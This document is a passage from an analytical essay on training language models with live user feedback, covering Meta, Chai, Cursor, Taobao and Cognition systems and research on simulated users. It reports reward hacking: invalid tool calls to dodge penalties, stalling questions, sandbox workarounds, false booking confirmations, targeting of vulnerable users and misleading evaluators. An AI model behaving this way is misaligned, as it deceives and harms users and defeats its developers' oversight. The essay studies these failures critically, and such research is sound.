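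Replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid copying raters' biases. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge's instructions can introduce a similar bias. They asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and some of the instructions rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained with instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The team had selected values likely to produce this effect, so the experiment shows only that it can happen.

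### Batch retraining with selection by users

The April update was batch retraining. OpenAI trained the model on collected feedback, tested it and then released it with fixed weights, so no online learning took place during the rollout. In response to complaints over the weekend, staff withdrew the model but did not retrain it in those few days.

Live feedback still affected the result at two stages. Ratings helped determine what the model learned, and the A/B test then favoured the version that users liked most. According to the employees, the test also favoured versions that users returned to more often, which a rating for a single reply doesn't measure. This is a real-world example of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied in simulation, where selection among trained models can reward behaviour that the training objective ignored. However, nothing published suggests that HH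 won by changing what its users wanted, and their existing taste for praise is enough to explain its success.

The slow schedule gave OpenAI's experts time to notice a problem before the public did. OpenAI released the update anyway, because it had no sycophancy test to confirm their impression and chose to trust the user data.

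## Live feedback at Meta and Cursor: measured gains and exploits

OpenAI published no measurements of how much users' ratings had changed ChatGPT. But Meta and Cursor have both published figures from training on live feedback, along with examples of how their models exploited the reward. Both companies measured their own products and chose which results to publish.

### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

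Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart emoji, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely related to whether new users stayed. When the share of replies that earned a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. However, people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

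The team trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 1 in 1,000 replies, so the team added more replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the training data. In tests on later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias against refusals.

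Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to help block releases that users would like less. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that P[Love] stays accurate when a model is trained to raise it.

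The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
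|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, more than the live heart rate in both cases, though the two scales are only roughly comparable.

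The paper's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too generous. Under the usual formula for comparing replies, the 0.25 drop in the helpfulness score means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, so choosing the lower weight protected helpfulness but not safety.

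### The goodbye exploit

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. P[Love] therefore gave farewells high scores, and training made them more common. The chatbot used phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" even when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the 0.3 weight said goodbye repeatedly.

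Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the 0.3 weight, because they saw no repeated goodbyes at 0.1. But compared with the baseline, the 0.1 version used "bye" nearly three times as often, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% rise in hearts. If they earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase more likely came from the model's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The length of replies hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

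A developer can count goodbyes and penalize them, but can't tell from a user's heart reaction whether a more cheerful answer about someone's relationship was better advice. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

### Chatbots trained for engagement

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, used live user behaviour in a simpler way, without changing the chatbot's weights. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or ask for a different reply. The chatbot normally generated four replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This increased average conversation length by up to 70%.

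A 30-day experiment compared reward models trained to predict different outcomes. The model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised the share of users who returned on day 30 by 12.1%. The model that predicted whether users would accept the reply without asking for another made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised the return rate by 24.7%. A model that combined the two raised it by 30.3%. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to Chai's commercial goal, and neither conversation length nor the return rate measures whether users benefited.

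Meta trained for engagement over a longer period. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch in July 2024 and tested them in week-long A/B tests, which measured how regularly people engaged ("breadth") and the amount of engagement among those who did ("depth"). The paper reports gains for seven of the eight. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

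Version 12 was the exception, with almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. It had beaten its predecessor on reward score in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, when successful versions typically won 50% to 65%. On internal testers' conversations, it won only 43.7%. The model had overfitted to the reward model and was also using far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Live testing caught a failure that had looked like a success on the main reward score, but only because the failure reduced engagement.

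Nie and colleagues also concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Like the other Meta team, which trained more directly on user reactions in the form of hearts, they found that users tended to give positive feedback at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers higher than questions. The team used predicted reactions only to help select replies for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging.

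When the team trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations, depth was 10.6% higher than with prompts from earlier versions. But the recent prompts include the model's previous replies, which it tends to imitate, so a live system can strengthen a habit that its reward model doesn't favour. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even though the team had hidden all emojis from the reward model.

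### How Cursor trains Tab and Composer

Cursor's rewards come from programmers' responses to its code suggestions. In Jain's simplified version of the reward for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The best policy therefore shows only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

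To train Tab, Cursor estimates how changing the weights would change the average reward J:

∇J = E[∇ ln π(a|s) × R(s, a)]

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is what Tab suggests and R is the reward. As in YouTube's REINFORCE training, each logged suggestion becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. Rejected suggestions have a negative reward, so they become less likely. The average is correct only for on-policy data, so Cursor collects fresh data after each update, whereas YouTube reweighted old data.

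The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions.

Composer's reward is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on it needs large batches even when the data is on-policy. They add that older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps, which is one reason for the five-hour cycle.

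In a live A/B test reported in March 2026, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post doesn't include sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to remain. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. At Chai, Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

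### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 1 point, and a difficult task has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.6 points on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

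The second exploit involved clarifying questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. Composer started asking them to postpone difficult work, because part of its reward depended on its edits and asking a question avoided the penalty for a risky one. In the simplified Tab reward, showing nothing also earns zero, but making a suggestion is better when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

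Meta's chatbots had the opposite problem, because training on user reactions favoured asking fewer questions. In both cases, the reward reflected how asking a question affected the model's feedback, which was a poor guide to whether the question was necessary.

### Does live use make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from data collection to reward calculation may contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to sustain, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to finish real work are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted exploit also effectively reveals a bug.

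Neither of Cursor's examples clearly supports this. Users may have noticed that a broken tool call left their task unfinished, but Cursor discarded the example before it could affect the reward. Cursor discovered the excessive clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, and its post doesn't mention user complaints. In both cases, training continued to favour the exploit until staff changed how they handled the data or calculated the reward.

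Developers can also catch models cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In some tasks, it had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

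In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes tell that a sandbox is fake and behaves differently there than in production. Live training avoids that difference because the model is trained during real use.

Users are most likely to expose cheating when they notice the failure quickly. If code doesn't run, a programmer will probably remove it or complain, and Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if the code works today and is hard to maintain in six months, the model will already have received the reward for writing it.

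*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found substantial delayed harms of this kind when it compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases persisted, and further analysis suggested that they slowed later development.

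These projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, before Composer's live training, and could use models from several companies, so the study does not show that live training makes code worse. It does suggest that programmers can keep code whose problems appear only months later, and a reward for kept edits would count that code as a success.

Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer because the user could judge a complete result. Users could then catch failures that are visible in the finished work, but they might still miss a security flaw. Seeing the complete result also does little to correct faults that users enjoy. Meta's users gave more hearts to a more cheerful chatbot even though its helpfulness score had fallen, just as ChatGPT's users had liked a more flattering one.

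*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, similarly claims that training directly on user feedback carries less risk of reward hacking than training on a reward model's predictions. In its A/B test, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for the reward model. However, the feedback signals took viewing duration into account, so the test mainly shows that direct feedback was slightly better at increasing a measure close to its own training target, not that the system exploited viewers less.

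### Daily updates and a sandbox alternative

The Chinese shopping site Taobao uses a language model to suggest searches on its home page, and updates the model every day using clicks as a reward. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily updates consistently increased the click rate in a ten-day A/B test. In a separate 30-day test, the whole system raised attributed orders by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. Orders are better evidence than clicks that people found something they wanted, but the gains in the 30-day test cannot be credited to the daily updates alone.

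Cognition, which develops the Windsurf code editor, used information about users without training on feedback from the public. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds bugs in recent code changes. The team measured how long in-house testers waited before switching away from an early version, then trained a new model in a sandbox with a penalty for slow answers. The penalty was based on the share of testers who would have switched away by then.

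The team first trained the model to find bugs and added the time penalty only in a second, shorter phase. When it used both rewards from the start, the model tended to give fast but shallow answers that missed real bugs. In-house testers tried successive versions and found that early ones flagged many harmless changes as bugs, so the team changed the reward to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms.

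## Experiments that train chatbots on simulated user approval

The exploits that Meta and Cursor reported were fairly mild, such as unnecessary goodbyes and questions. It would be unethical to test whether a chatbot learns to encourage a real person's drug use, so researchers have used language models to play the users. These experiments have produced much more harmful behaviour, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers designed the simulated users.

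### Four kinds of conversation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, they sampled 160 conversations, and another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, which learns from examples individually labeled good or bad, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

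| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | A conversation with no mention of an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, ignore the error or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on harmful acts | The user trying the act and enjoying it | To play down the dangers so that more users tried it |
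| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on harmful acts. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

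Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the design are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful risk had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it would in a real product.

### Why the model targeted 2% of users

In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour, but it advised everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart because its input included notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

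Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 7. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that gives everyone good advice has an average rating of 6.94, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A model that encourages only the gameable users averages 7.04. That is only 0.1 points better overall than giving everyone good advice, but it is five points better in conversations with gameable users, so training still favors changing the replies they get.

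Williams and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to be told that a user was gullible. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster, perhaps because describing them as gullible had made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during a two-turn conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

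In these follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable, which makes targeting easier. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement maximizes the expected rating only if the user is at least 50% likely to be gameable. If half of users are gameable, any clue that a user is gameable is enough. If only 2% are, a clue must be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the 2% experiment could be that reliable because the researchers had generated them differently for each group. Nobody has shown that real conversations contain equally reliable clues.

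### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

The researchers gave the trained models two sycophancy tests from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. In one, the user asks a quiz question and suggests an answer, and in the other, the user asks for feedback on writing or mathematics that they claim to like or to have written. The researchers also used a toxicity test, in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user in training was gameable. In the 2% experiment, the trained models scored no differently from the original model.

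None of these tests includes a vulnerable person seeking approval for a harmful plan, so they did not trigger the learned behaviour. But the behaviour also appeared in scenarios that weren't used in training, and a model trained to give advice on harmful acts consistently lied about bookings. A more suitable test would use conversations similar to those in the training data, but outside evaluators usually don't have that data.

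Asking the model to explain its reasoning did not solve the problem either. When a therapy model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Williams and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Safety data and filtering

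The first mitigation mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the mitigation had worked.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried judging with general instructions, a list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

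In the booking setting, the judge had access to the failed bookings, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is an example of the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern. The judge often failed to flag the new behaviour as harmful.

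The judge was better at recognising harm in the therapy and politics settings, yet the trained models still behaved harmfully. The judge removed the worst examples, but the models learned from the borderline ones it accepted, probably because these received the highest ratings among the accepted replies. Each round of training then reinforced them, and the next round started from the resulting model.

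Changing the reward may work better than filtering the results. *TherapyGym* (2026) also trained a chatbot on simulated patients, but rewarded it for clinical skill and safety instead of the patients' approval. Human raters' scores for its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the rate of safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Training on simulated patients therefore doesn't always produce a harmful chatbot. This approach relies on therapy's agreed standard of good practice, and many everyday conversations have no such standard.

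### Whether larger models are safer

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied the effect of size more systematically, training 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were gameable, and the main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than the others.

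In therapy talk, larger models were less harmful, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They were more harmful in the other settings, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics.

The therapy prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and explicitly described the user's vulnerability. The advice prompt described a general chatbot, so the model had to recognise gameable users from their validation-seeking style. When the researchers presented the advice chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful. The pattern from the therapy setting appeared only when they also described the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at both responding to explicit warnings and exploiting subtle hints that someone wants approval.

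Larger models were not always safer in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. One 4-billion-parameter chat model started out safe, treating both groups alike, but ended up more harmful than smaller models in its family. Of seven safety benchmarks, only a sycophancy test usefully predicted harm, and it did so strongly only in the advice setting.

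The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to each prompt and reinforced the better ones, so training could strengthen a harmful reply only if it appeared among those five. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from 160 conversations, which makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to enter the training data. A live chatbot is closer to Williams and colleagues' method, because it usually shows one reply per message and collects ratings across many users.

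### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) studied a milder kind of approval, in which an audience chooses between two messages. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or news stories. For each one, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between them. Training reinforced the winning message. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

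With text feedback, the trained models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests, depending on the task. GPT-4o then checked how often their messages contained several kinds of harmful content.

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
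| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose even though the prompts told the models to remain truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, which is about three more posts per hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated measurements.

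Humans checked GPT-4o's judgements on only 20 messages for each kind of content, too few to tell whether it wrongly flags one message in a hundred. That error rate would matter when the measured rates are around 1% or 2%.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still increased, by averages of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%.

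The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. Simulated buyers can therefore predict some human preferences, but people may have been rewarding the style of the descriptions rather than the false claims. El and Zou note that real users could check facts and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

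### Evidence from human evaluators

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training for approval can mislead real people. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators, who earned more for correct judgements, then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

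One experiment trained a question-answering model using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, although its accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming tasks, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

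The trained question-answering model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model was rewarded when a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

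They also tried to detect faulty programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on this one.

Williams and colleagues consider these results a conservative estimate of what user feedback could do, because a model knows little about a paid evaluator but may know a lot about its user. This is a good argument about targeting, but users can also find out things that Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not. For example, a user who arrives at a hotel and finds no reservation will know that the chatbot lied, though they may already have given it a thumbs-up.

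*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested political persuasion in a larger study, with almost 77,000 British adults. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, software then chose the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points for open-source models and by 0.63 points for models that their developers had trained extensively.

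In the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, these models had instructions to persuade. Giving them information about the individual user increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, which is some evidence against strong targeting. But an average across ordinary adults is weak evidence about a small group that is unusually easy to influence.

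### Is a small minority enough?

Williams and colleagues built gameable users into their experiment, which is an obvious objection to it. They reply that the danger remains even if most real users are sensible, as long as a small minority rewards harmful answers. Two percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 10 million people. Williams and colleagues also point out that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms that trained on user feedback. These cases are weak evidence that the training was the cause, since such platforms may also attract more vulnerable users.

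The reply is convincing about numbers, but it leaves open whether a model could recognise the minority and whether their ratings would outweigh other rewards. Meta's experiment with hearts, for example, combined user reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The simulated conversations were also short. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two turns. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective over long conversations, but their experiments don't show this.

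A company with a live chatbot could test much of this without exposing anyone to a more harmful model. It could take conversations in which people disclosed an addiction, ask clinicians to identify harmful replies, and count how often users gave those replies a thumbs-up. It could also train two copies of a model on the same logs, one with the users' ratings and one without, and send both the same messages while changing only the description of the user. If training on the ratings had led the model to target vulnerable users, the copy trained with them would give more harmful answers when the description suggested vulnerability.

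Measuring the effect on people would require volunteers. One possible method, from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants change their beliefs or behaviour. The paper's experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Researchers could run such tests before and after training on user feedback. They could also repeat the booking experiment with paid volunteers and imaginary trips, so that nobody would miss a real holiday because of a false confirmation.

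## How much optimization pressure user feedback exerts

The simulated chatbots that learned to encourage harmful plans were trained almost entirely on user approval. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI combine users' reactions with other rewards, which probably weakens the pressure to please them. It is hard to say by how much, because optimization pressure can mean several things and the companies publish figures for only some of them.

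### What pressure can mean

A developer could measure the pressure from user feedback by:

- the weight of user feedback in the reward. Meta's weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts made up 9% and 23% of its total weights. But a reward that hardly varies between replies has little effect at any weight.
- the distance between the trained model and the starting model, usually as a KL divergence.
- the number of rounds of feedback and training.
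- the amount of information in the labels, which limits how well training can tell good replies from bad ones.
- the number of candidate versions that the company compares on live metrics before it releases one.

KL divergence is the most common measure of optimization pressure, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against using it to compare different training methods. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning increased KL divergence much more than picking the best of several replies did, for a similar gain. Changes unrelated to the reward also increase KL divergence, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

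### Choosing the best of four replies

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on users' heart reactions with best-of-N sampling. The model generates N replies to a prompt (here, four), a reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring reply more likely.

Suppose the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly. A reply that outscores a share *u* of the starting model's replies then becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely. With N at 4, the very best reply becomes four times as likely and a middling one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives a limit on the KL divergence:

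KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true value when the model is very unlikely to write the same reply twice, as with long answers. If a model can only answer yes or no, and starts out equally likely to give either, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner beats a fresh reply from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

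If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four replies scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. No method with the same divergence, 0.64 nats, could do much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a divergence of K nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 1.13 in this case.

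The gain in real quality is smaller because the reward model's scores contain errors. If half the variance in the scores is random error, the winner's quality is only 0.73 standard deviations above average.

### How repeated rounds add up

The figure of 0.64 nats is for one round of selection. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each and sampled replies iteratively, so the model could keep building on what it had already learned. Each step amounts to much less than a full round of selection, but the whole run could have moved the model further than 0.64 nats.

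*BOND* (2024) describes a method for training a model to imitate best-of-N sampling. It notes that applying best-of-N sampling M times is equivalent to picking the best of N^M replies from the original model.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Average score (standard deviations above the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
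| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 |
| 10 | Best of 1,048,576 | 12.86 | 4.87 |

These numbers assume normally distributed scores, perfect imitation and the same reward model throughout. Under these assumptions, ten rounds of mild selection are as strong as picking the highest-scoring reply out of a million. The score rises more slowly in later rounds because the replies become more alike.

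A KL penalty prevents this accumulation only if the developer measures divergence from the original model rather than from the latest version. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier. It did not give a better model at a given divergence from the original, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

The total KL divergence also depends on whether the updates move the model in the same direction. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If 100 updates each move a model by 0.01 nats, the total is 100 nats when they all move it the same way, but about 1 nat when their directions are unrelated. On Cursor's five-hour schedule, 100 updates would take three weeks. Over that time, random noise in the feedback mostly cancels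 out, but the effect of a steady preference among users, such as a liking for praise, accumulates.

### How much the labels can support

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on 100,000 replies that had received a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so it takes about 100 million replies to collect 100,000 with hearts. A chatbot with 10 million daily users who each receive ten replies a day could do this in a day, while one with 10,000 such users would need almost three years.

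Rare reactions also carry little information. Knowing whether a reply received a heart provides at most 0.011 bits on average, while a rater's choice between two evenly matched replies provides up to 1 bit. Heart data from 100 million replies therefore carries at most about as much information as 1.1 million such comparisons.

Scarce labels don't limit how hard a developer can train, because the finished reward model can score any number of new replies. But they do limit how much of that training is useful. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the largest possible gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

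√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the divergence, M the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If *p* is one in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 nats, and a million support 7.6. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 20%.

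The team tested the role of M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its judgements, then used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies. The best true score rose in line with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. However, ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general result that extra labels bring diminishing gains. The team did not test this relationship with human labels or by training a chatbot.

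### When a higher score means a worse model

Training can also go past the point where it stops helping. The reward model's score keeps rising, while true quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by using one large reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. This model supplied the labels for smaller reward models, which then served as proxies in training. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

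- for best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

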